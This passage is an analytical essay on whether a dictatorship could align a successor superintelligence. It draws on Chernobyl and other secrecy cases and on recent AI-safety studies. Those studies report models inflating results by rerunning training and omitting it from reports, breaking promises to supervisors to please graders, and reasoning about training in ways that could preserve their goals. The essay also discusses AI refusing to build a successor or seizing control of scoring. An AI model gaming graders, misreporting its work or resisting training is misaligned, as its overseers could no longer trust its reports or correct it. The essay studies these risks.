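An AI adviser could bypass the chain of officials. It has no family to protect or career to lose, and a copy of it could read every test result and report directly to the ruler. Herd expected that a ruler with a loyal superintelligence could get an honest answer to any question. Even a near-human-level AI, if honest, could tell him that a laboratory director had hidden a failed test, which would make it a better source of information than most dictators have.

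But the ruler most needs advice about whether his AI systems are aligned, and the AI advising him is one of those systems. In the earlier illustration, the risk of a misaligned successor is about 50 per cent, which includes a 17 per cent chance that the present AI is misaligned. Suppose the ruler asks the present AI whether the successor is safe, and that an aligned AI would notice 80 per cent of misaligned successors, while a misaligned one would always say the successor is safe.

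After the adviser gives a favourable answer, the risk is still about 32 per cent, and almost three quarters of it comes from cases in which the adviser is misaligned. Even if an aligned adviser never missed a problem, the risk would fall only to 25 per cent, because the adviser might still be misaligned. To reduce the risk much further, the ruler needs independent evidence about the adviser's motives, so he again faces the alignment problem he hoped the adviser would solve.

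A dictator could also make an honest AI adviser dishonest by ordering engineers to retrain it whenever its advice annoys him. After several rounds, it may have learned to say what he wants to hear. One researcher told Mills that AI systems smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and training them to please a ruler makes that easier.

### The flaw that engineers knew about before Chernobyl

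The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. Operators slow a reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and in an emergency they lower all of them at once. In the RBMK, the Soviet design used at Chernobyl, an emergency shutdown that began with the rods fully raised could briefly speed up the reaction in the bottom of the core. A 1992 report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that this effect was probably a decisive contributor to the explosion.

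Engineers had identified the problem in 1983 during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to a letter about those tests, translated by the private website Forgotten Chernobyl, there were slightly weaker effects of the same kind at Chernobyl's unit 3 and at unit 4, the reactor that later exploded.

The chief designer told other plants about the discovery and promised changes, but made none. The plants didn't adopt the operating restrictions he recommended either. According to the IAEA report, many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise, but they did, in almost every detail, on the night of the accident.

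There had been other warnings. An accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975 had already revealed major weaknesses in the design, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know its nature or causes. A department chief in the KGB, the Soviet security service, called the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants the most dangerous, because their design left practically no way to build a protective shell around the reactor. Even if a ruler's secret police correctly warn him of dangers his engineers won't report, the warning is useless unless someone acts on it.

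Fear of punishment explains only part of this. Engineers did report the rod problem in writing to other organisations, but nobody outside the nuclear industry had both the knowledge and the power to force a fix. The IAEA's advisers found that the Soviet regulator wasn't independent and that officials had approved the design although it broke many of the country's own safety rules. The advisers thought a competent independent review would surely have exposed the flaws.

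Outsiders later corrected the official account of the Chernobyl accident. Documents in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) show that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, heard on 3 July 1986 that the reactor's design was partly to blame. The head of the investigation also reported 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the previous five-year plan, 381 of them at plants with RBMK reactors. Yet when Soviet experts explained the accident to foreign colleagues in Vienna that August, they put almost all the blame on the operators and didn't mention the control rods. Some foreign analysts couldn't reproduce the explosion from the data they had been given, so they looked for another cause and identified the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' role in 1987.

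### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* describes how the authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. Officials attributed the outbreak to natural causes for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) traced the source of the outbreak by mapping its victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from a military laboratory, and livestock had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. The researchers concluded that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory into the air.

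Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. They soon noticed, but some spores had already escaped. He thought that if the wind had blown towards the city, hundreds of thousands might have died.

The case shows how little an accident can hurt a regime that controls the doctors and the newspapers. If a company killed 66 people in an American city, it would face lawsuits, its sales would collapse, and its competitors would change their filters. These accounts don't show that engineers ignored a known flaw, as they did at Chernobyl, or that the leaders in Moscow were deceived.

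### Castle Bravo and secrecy in a democracy

Democratic governments also run secret programmes. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Nielsen explains that the designers had assumed one of the bomb's two forms of lithium, lithium-7, would be inert, but it reacted and produced far more fuel for the explosion. More than a thousand people suffered serious radiation exposure.

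Nielsen adds that in 1946 physicists had correctly calculated that a hydrogen bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. That calculation mattered more than the later one, which was badly wrong, and secrecy left few outsiders able to check either. Wider review might have caught the lithium error, but that is uncertain. Engineers had already found the problem with Chernobyl's rods and shelved the finding, whereas nobody had yet found the lithium error.

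The American government at first denied that the test had harmed the Marshall Islanders. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, published a paper proving that it had. A Japanese fishing boat caught in the fallout had returned to port with a sick crew, and Japanese newspapers reported the story about two weeks after the test.

The truth came out much faster than at Sverdlovsk at least partly because the fallout had crossed a border, which let foreigners do much of the exposing. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk stayed inside a closed country, so democracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Chernobyl's radioactive dust also crossed a border, reaching Sweden, about 900 miles away, in roughly a day, and Swedish experts worked out much of what had happened.

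Democracies also ignore flaws they know about. Three months before Chernobyl, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew. Engineers at a contractor had recommended against launching in cold weather because they doubted the rubber seals would hold, but managers overruled them. A presidential commission published the cause that June, two months before Soviet experts in Vienna left the control rods' flaw out of their account of Chernobyl.

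Whether anyone finds an unknown fault seems to depend more on secrecy than on the type of regime, because secrecy limits how many people can look. The type of regime matters more after a fault is found, because in a democracy courts, legislators and reporters can force officials to respond. A dictator can also extend secrecy to every programme, while a democracy usually limits it to a few. The faction's successor project would be as secret as Castle Bravo, and a failure would not lead to a public inquiry like the one that followed Challenger.

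A national regime would still have foreign observers, but they would be less useful than they were after the Castle Bravo test in 1954 or the Chernobyl accident in 1986, because training a dangerous AI produces no radioactive fallout for them to detect. Foreign scientists might learn of a failure only when the AI acted outside the country. Under a global regime, there would be no independent scientists abroad.

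### Evidence from comparing countries

Four accidents can't establish how much the type of regime matters, particularly since they became famous for the lessons they seemed to offer. A comparison of many countries would be better evidence. The economist Matthew Kahn studied deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002, and found that democracies and countries with better institutions had fewer deaths. His results are evidence about how well governments prepare for and respond to disasters, but not about whether their engineers find the flaws in their own designs.

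To study industrial accidents this way, researchers would have to compare countries with similar wealth and equipment, and count the years each plant had operated as well as its accidents. They would also have to account for concealment. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. Governments that exaggerate growth probably hide some bad news too. A database that relied on official reports would have listed the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak as food poisoning for a decade, making the Soviet Union look safer than it was.

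Researchers could reduce this bias by counting accidents that are hard to hide, such as airliner crashes. The results might still have little relevance to AI, because airlines everywhere buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers and follow international rules, while a closed regime building its own superintelligence would have no such suppliers or rules.

### Whether a ruler could build his own checks

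The best reply is that a ruler secure in power has more reason to be careful than a company does. Executives can take their profits, blame a competitor or move to another firm while strangers bear much of the risk, but a ruler who loses control of his successor AI loses his country and perhaps his life. He should therefore want inspectors who will stop him from making that mistake, and he has the money to hire them.

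This is right about an AI takeover, although the ruler still weighs only his own death where the public would count everyone's. It applies much less to smaller accidents. The Soviet leaders didn't live in the strip south of the laboratory. If an AI system corrupts a hospital's records or kills workers in a distant factory, the ruler loses little, and his officials have good reason to hide it. But developers could learn from such failures before a larger one occurs. Even a ruler who cares only about catastrophe therefore needs honest reports about minor accidents, and to get them he has to protect people who embarrass his government.

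The Soviet Union improved its reactors after Chernobyl. The IAEA report lists faster emergency shutdown, additional neutron absorbers in the core, and a system that required two keys to bypass the emergency protection. At the Politburo's meeting in July 1986, officials tried to shift the blame but also disagreed openly and questioned the leadership. So a one-party state could acknowledge bad news and act on it, at least under Mikhail Gorbachev, who was encouraging more open discussion. But it made these changes after the disaster, and a faction that had lost control of its successor AI might no longer be able to act.

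A ruler could try to get the same honesty in advance. He could pay large rewards for proven faults, promise that nobody will suffer for reporting one, and have two teams examine the successor AI without knowing each other's results. Suppose each team finds a dangerous flaw 70 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it 9 per cent of the time. But if both teams are afraid to delay a launch the ruler wants, they may miss the same flaws, and the second team then adds almost nothing.

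The inspectors' independence also depends on what they can do when the ruler disagrees with them. If they can only advise, he may overrule them when he is old and impatient. But a new ruler surrounded by rivals is unlikely to let anyone block a launch, because that would give them control over the thing he wants most. If Egorov and Sonin's argument applies here, a more secure ruler could risk appointing abler and more independent people. A regime that can wait twenty years might therefore develop better inspectors than one that has to build in its second year because a foreign rival is close behind.

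A group of rulers might be better than one at finding a successor's faults. In the five-member faction of the opening case, an executive who fears that the successor will favour the head of government has a reason to look for the successor's faults and enough power to make the others listen. He would also exaggerate them, much as rival companies do. His criticism would help the faction only while the head of government couldn't remove him, so any member who wants the successor launched sooner has another reason to attempt a purge.

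## How a closed regime would try to align stronger AI

Inspectors can tell a ruler that his successor AI is unsafe, but someone still has to do the research that makes it obey. After a seizure, few people are both able to do this work and trusted by the regime. Suppose 50 such people remain. The regime's data centres can run millions of copies of a near-human-level AI, so AI will do most of the alignment research. The 50 researchers will mostly choose the questions and check the answers.

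If 100,000 copies each write one report a week, and 50 researchers can each check two properly, the researchers read 100 reports, or one in a thousand. That is enough to detect widespread flaws. If a tenth of the reports contain a serious flaw and a careful reader spots half of such flaws, the researchers will almost certainly find one in the first week. If only one report in a hundred is flawed, their chance is about 40 per cent in the first week and 99 per cent within ten weeks. But if the only flaw that matters is in the report that engineers will use to train the successor, checking 100 reports at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of catching it. The researchers therefore have to identify the most important reports, which requires understanding the whole project.

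### Carlsmith's three security factors

Carlsmith names three "security factors" that largely determine whether anyone reaches superintelligence safely. *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how risky a given kind of development is. *Capability restraint* means deliberately slowing AI development. He imagines explorers in a dark cave with slime that releases poison gas if anything touches it. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the slime has melted.

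A regime without a close foreign rival can readily restrain AI development, because it can stop every laboratory in the country without opposition from shareholders. Only the ruler's patience limits how long the restraint lasts. To make progress on safety, the regime has ample computing power and AI labour but few people with good judgment. Carlsmith points out that developers also benefit from published research and shared testing methods. A closed regime can read what foreigners publish, but nobody outside will correct its secret work.

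The regime is weakest at risk evaluation, since it has lost outside scrutiny and its staff are afraid to report problems. Measuring what an AI can do is hard even for testers who have nothing to fear. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of the tasks (METR 2026). According to R&D World, the time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. When METR left those attempts out, it got 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It could publish that admission even though OpenAI had the right to review and approve its post, whereas a tester employed by a dictator might have to choose one of the figures.

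Carlsmith's model also includes a developer's "safety range", which extends up to the most capable AI the developer can build and use safely. A commenter on a later essay in the series objected that this range depends on more than technique, because a company with its usual internal disorganization might be able to safely deploy only a weaker system than it could if it did everything right. Carlsmith replied that he had acknowledged this complication but preferred a simple model. The complication is important for a regime because, even if its engineers developed a sound method, its officials could skip steps to meet the ruler's deadline.

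### The sweet spot for AI-assisted safety work

In the later essay, Carlsmith argues for using AI labour to strengthen all three security factors. If AI speeds up capability research but people still have to do the safety work by hand, he expects capability to outpace safety quickly unless developers show a lot of restraint. He calls the best time for AI-assisted safety work the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the measures people have taken to prevent it. A developer would try to reach this stage, stay there as long as possible, and get as much safety work as it could from its AI.

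A faction with obedient near-human-level AI seems to start in the sweet spot, and a freeze could keep it there. But whether AI can disempower people depends on what they have put under its control as well as on how capable it is. A system that could not overpower a country run and defended by people might overpower one where copies of it command the drones and run the ministries. The more a regime uses AI to replace people it distrusts, the less capable that AI can become before the regime leaves the sweet spot. Using some of the AI's labour to secure its computer networks would help, but the regime would probably be safer if it left more of the army to people, which the ruler has obvious reasons not to do.

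Carlsmith doubts that developers can count on a period when AI is useful enough for safety work but not yet dangerous. AI might become dangerous before it becomes useful enough, or progress might be so fast that the useful period hardly matters. A global regime that can enforce a freeze could solve the second problem by halting progress, but not the first. Carlsmith also lists three basic objections to relying on AI for safety work. People may not be able to judge the work well enough to get good work out of the AI. An AI that wants power may sabotage safety research while doing other jobs properly. And an AI capable enough to help may already be capable enough to take over.

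Some people conclude that human researchers must make radical progress on alignment first. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders favour a global pause until people have greatly improved human intelligence, for instance by running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. The main appeal of these enhanced researchers is that they would have human motives by default. A dictator would probably see those motives as the main problem, because the researchers could be as ambitious as the people he has spent years removing, and they would be cleverer than he is.

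### How well AI does open-ended research

The regime's plan assumes that its AI can do alignment research, but an AI that can help take over a country may not be able to. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers before the papers became public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment work. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, and a separate computing budget. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

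The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments, with hardly any help. But the original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had begun with sensible ideas and dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for about 40 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, often for the same faults the human experts later found, the agents added caveats to their claims and carried on. A second model made nearly all the same mistakes.

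Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers, which could have made them either better judges or less open to other approaches. Still, these failures would matter a great deal to the regime, because its 50 researchers are there to notice when a whole line of work is mistaken, and they can read only a thousandth of the output. AI reviewers might help them choose what to read, but both papers in the study were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether their AI reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected any paper.

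AI agents do much better when a computer can score their work. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which agents improved methods for training a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, and outperformed a limited human baseline. This resembles the regime's task, but the experimenters could measure how well the strong model performed. The regime has no similar way to measure whether a successor will stay loyal once it can overpower its controllers. Its AI may therefore speed up capability research, which produces clear scores, more than it speeds up the alignment research the regime needs most.

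An AI judged by scores can also inflate them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved at best 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

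Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also made borrowed ideas sound new. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating, but concluded that people would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

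Kirgis and colleagues, in contrast, found no significant cheating of this kind. Their agents started with exciting claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The two studies used different models and different tasks. Epoch set a baseline to beat, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that experts would respect. Neither study shows which difference mattered. If the task mattered, a ruler who demands a rising safety score every month could get less honest research than one who asks for a frank report.

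AI can also choose what to study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent produced five papers on questions it had chosen itself. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near workshop quality, but low on novelty and generality. In trial runs, the kind of research the agent did depended on the one or two sentences that set the area. A ruler who worded those sentences carelessly could therefore misdirect the research of 100,000 copies.

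These weaknesses may not last. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and a regime that can wait twenty years doesn't have to rely on the AI it had at the start. But an AI that is better at research is also closer to being the successor, so the regime cannot wait for these weaknesses to fade without relaxing its freeze.

### An AI that works for whoever scores it

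An AI that wants what its developers want and an AI that wants high scores behave identically when the scoring matches the developers' wishes. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed what a model believed about its scoring (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences were reversed. Both copies then received a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but could finish the task by breaking that promise.

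The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points during training that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The later version's honesty therefore depended much more on what it thought would earn a high score.

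To check that the model wasn't just becoming more sensitive to authority in general, Højmark and colleagues ran similar comparisons on harmless matters of coding style, with users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law as other authorities. On average across 14 evaluations, the grader's influence on the model grew during training, while the other authorities' influence relative to one another changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. The method also worked on most of the models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a known party, but it worked less well on the one trained to please users. The o3 models tested were intermediate versions, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released.

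The result suggests that an AI may not obey a ruler just because he is the ruler. In the experiment, OpenAI's leadership had the ruler's role, and the late version often followed the grader instead. A ruler can't score millions of outputs himself, so a few engineers and many AI systems would do the grading. His successor AI might learn to please these graders, who in turn are trying to please him, and it could look perfectly loyal for years. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a system has no reason to keep satisfying graders who can no longer affect what it cares about, and that in the extreme it might try to seize control of the scoring. A superintelligent successor would have the best chance of doing so.

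Engineers would like to look inside the AI to see what it wants, and they can already do this to a small extent. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading in those episodes. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

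A patient regime could spend many years improving such tools. It would still have to find out whether they work on a system more capable than any it has studied. For that, it could rely only on the judgment of its 50 researchers and what its current AI told them.

### Whether loyalty to one person is easier to instil

A dictator wants AI to serve him. In some ways, that is a much simpler goal to teach than the one companies have, which is to make their AI helpful, honest and harmless to millions of people who often disagree with one another.

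In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define alignment by its target, the person or group whose goals the AI is supposed to share. The target can range from one ruler to every being whose interests matter morally. They argue that designers can use many current alignment techniques to direct an AI towards either good or malicious goals. They also observe that helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict, and that users exploit these conflicts to get forbidden answers. An AI that served only one ruler would have fewer such conflicts, and it could ask him when it was unsure what he wanted.

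None of this shows that loyalty to one person is easier to instil, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't claim that it is. They distinguish *static* alignment, in which the AI shares its target's present goals, from *dynamic* alignment, in which the AI's goals change as the target's do. The ruler needs dynamic alignment, because a statically aligned AI might keep pursuing goals he had abandoned and treat him as an obstacle. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current techniques produce.

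An AI that accepts correction endangers the ruler in a different way, because anyone who gets hold of the controls can correct it too. If he makes it refuse correction by anyone else, the engineers can't fix it after he dies. He could let it accept correction from an heir, but the heir might use it to take power early. An AI that cares about people in general avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't need to know who is in charge to decide not to harm them.

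Broad values would also help the ruler if his engineers made a mistake. An AI that lost its loyalty to him but still disliked killing people might leave him alive. An AI that had learned to care only about him would lack that reluctance. He has probably also trained it to do things that a kinder AI would refuse. Kirgis and colleagues mention *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to give harmful answers in one narrow area can make it behave badly in others. Training an AI to be ruthless with dissidents might therefore make it ruthless with other people too.

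A single person's wishes may be easier to specify than humanity's values. But when alignment is hard, the difficulty is getting a system to pursue the intended goal at all, and a shorter description of the goal doesn't obviously help with that.

### Passing goals through ten generations

A regime can make each leap smaller by building a series of systems, each of which helps align the next. Carlsmith quotes an old OpenAI plan to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then align stronger systems step by step. He also quotes Leahy and colleagues, who call this an ordering error because people must align the first AI before they can safely use it to align others. They say that somewhere in the story "alignment gets implicitly solved". For a faction, the objection applies both to its first AI and to each later step. The first AI's obedience during the seizure is weak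 evidence of loyalty if a disloyal AI would have obeyed too.

Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of passing on the intended goals, the steps are independent, and nobody can repair a failure. The chance that the goals survive ten steps is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and after twenty steps it is about 36 per cent. If the faction is only 83 per cent sure that its first AI is aligned, as in one of the earlier illustrations, the ten-step figure falls to about 50 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance over ten steps, the regime needs each step to succeed about 99.5 per cent of the time.

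The assumptions matter more than the formula. The table changes one or two of them at a time. In every case, the first attempt at the first step has a 95 per cent chance of success.

| What happens at each step | Chance that the goals survive ten steps |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, 95% each | 60% |
| Shared methods, which are either mostly sound or badly flawed | 81% |
| Checkers catch 80% of failures, and engineers try again | 90% |
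| Checkers catch only 20% of failures | 66% |
| Methods improve, so the failure rate halves with each generation | 90% |
| Alignment gets harder, so the failure rate rises by one point a generation, from 5% to 14% | 37% |

Shared errors improve the result in the second row. The row assumes a 90 per cent chance that the methods are sound and work 99 per cent of the time at every step, and a 10 per cent chance that they are flawed and work only 59 per cent of the time. Flawed methods would almost certainly lose the goals somewhere in ten steps, but the goals can be lost only once, and sound methods would probably keep working throughout. If the errors were independent, the regime would face a new risk of failure at every generation.

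But shared errors also make failures harder to catch. If the AI that checks a new system has the same blind spot as the AI that trained it, the regime could be in the fourth row while believing it is in the third. Engineers who keep changing a system until it passes the checks may just end up with one that is better at passing them, so a second attempt is not independent of the first. The regime may also get no second attempt at the last steps in the chain, where a failure does the most damage.

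Smaller steps don't necessarily help. If the regime doubles the number of steps to twenty and each becomes half as risky, the chance that all of them succeed is still about 60 per cent. If halving the size of a step cuts its risk to a quarter, because the older system understands the newer one much better, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. Nobody knows how the risk varies with the size of the step. A regime without rivals could at least take small steps and study each system for years, which a company racing its competitors could not.

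### Whether the AI would want a successor

The calculation treats each AI as a tool that succeeds or fails at passing on goals, but an AI with its own goals might refuse to build a stronger one. The economist Joshua Gans made this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). He considered an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which could make far more if it took resources from people. Under some designs, it could gain enough power to do this only by creating another AI that specialises in gaining power. It would then face the same control problem that people have with it, since the new AI might keep the resources. If it couldn't solve that problem, it would make more paperclips by not creating the new AI.

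Gans's conclusion depends on how AI improves itself. An AI that can become more capable while keeping its goals intact doesn't have the problem, and one that has learned to align others might solve it. Also, unlike in the paperclip maker's case, a ruler decides whether to build a successor to a faction's AI. If the AI refuses to help, he may retrain it or find another system that will.

Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of achieving its own goals if nobody builds a successor, but only a 2 per cent chance if another AI builds one. Suppose also that its refusal would stop the project a quarter of the time. Refusing then gives it a 4 per cent chance overall. If helping would give it a 5 per cent chance of passing its goals on to the successor, it should help, even though it would rather nobody built one. Gans's argument works best when the AI can prevent the project,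 which is unlikely when the ruler has several AI systems to choose from.

An aligned AI would have a different reason to hesitate if it thought the successor could escape control. It should warn the ruler, but if he insists, it should probably obey, because he trained it to. An AI with broader values might refuse, which would protect the public from a reckless launch, but a dictator is likely to remove those values because they could lead the AI to refuse him.

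At least one current model sometimes considers how training affects its successors. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed this in ordinary tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely in future models, and took this into account when deciding what to do. In their examples, it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those goals. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of the model trying to work out what would be rewarded.

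OpenAI found similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In some examples, the model added warnings with training in mind, or asked its developers to exclude an output from training or give it a negative reward. In others, it considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. These models were thinking about individual training updates, not deciding whether to help build a superintelligence, and neither group of researchers found an AI refusing to help with a successor. But the examples include both warnings and compliance, so a regime shouldn't assume its AI will always respond the same way.

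A warning would be hard for the ruler to interpret. An aligned AI would warn him about a successor that might not obey him, but a misaligned one might give the same warning about a successor that would, because that successor wouldn't share its goals. Silence would reassure him no more than approval from a misaligned adviser. He could act on a warning with some confidence only if the AI pointed to a specific fault that his few trusted researchers could reproduce without its help.
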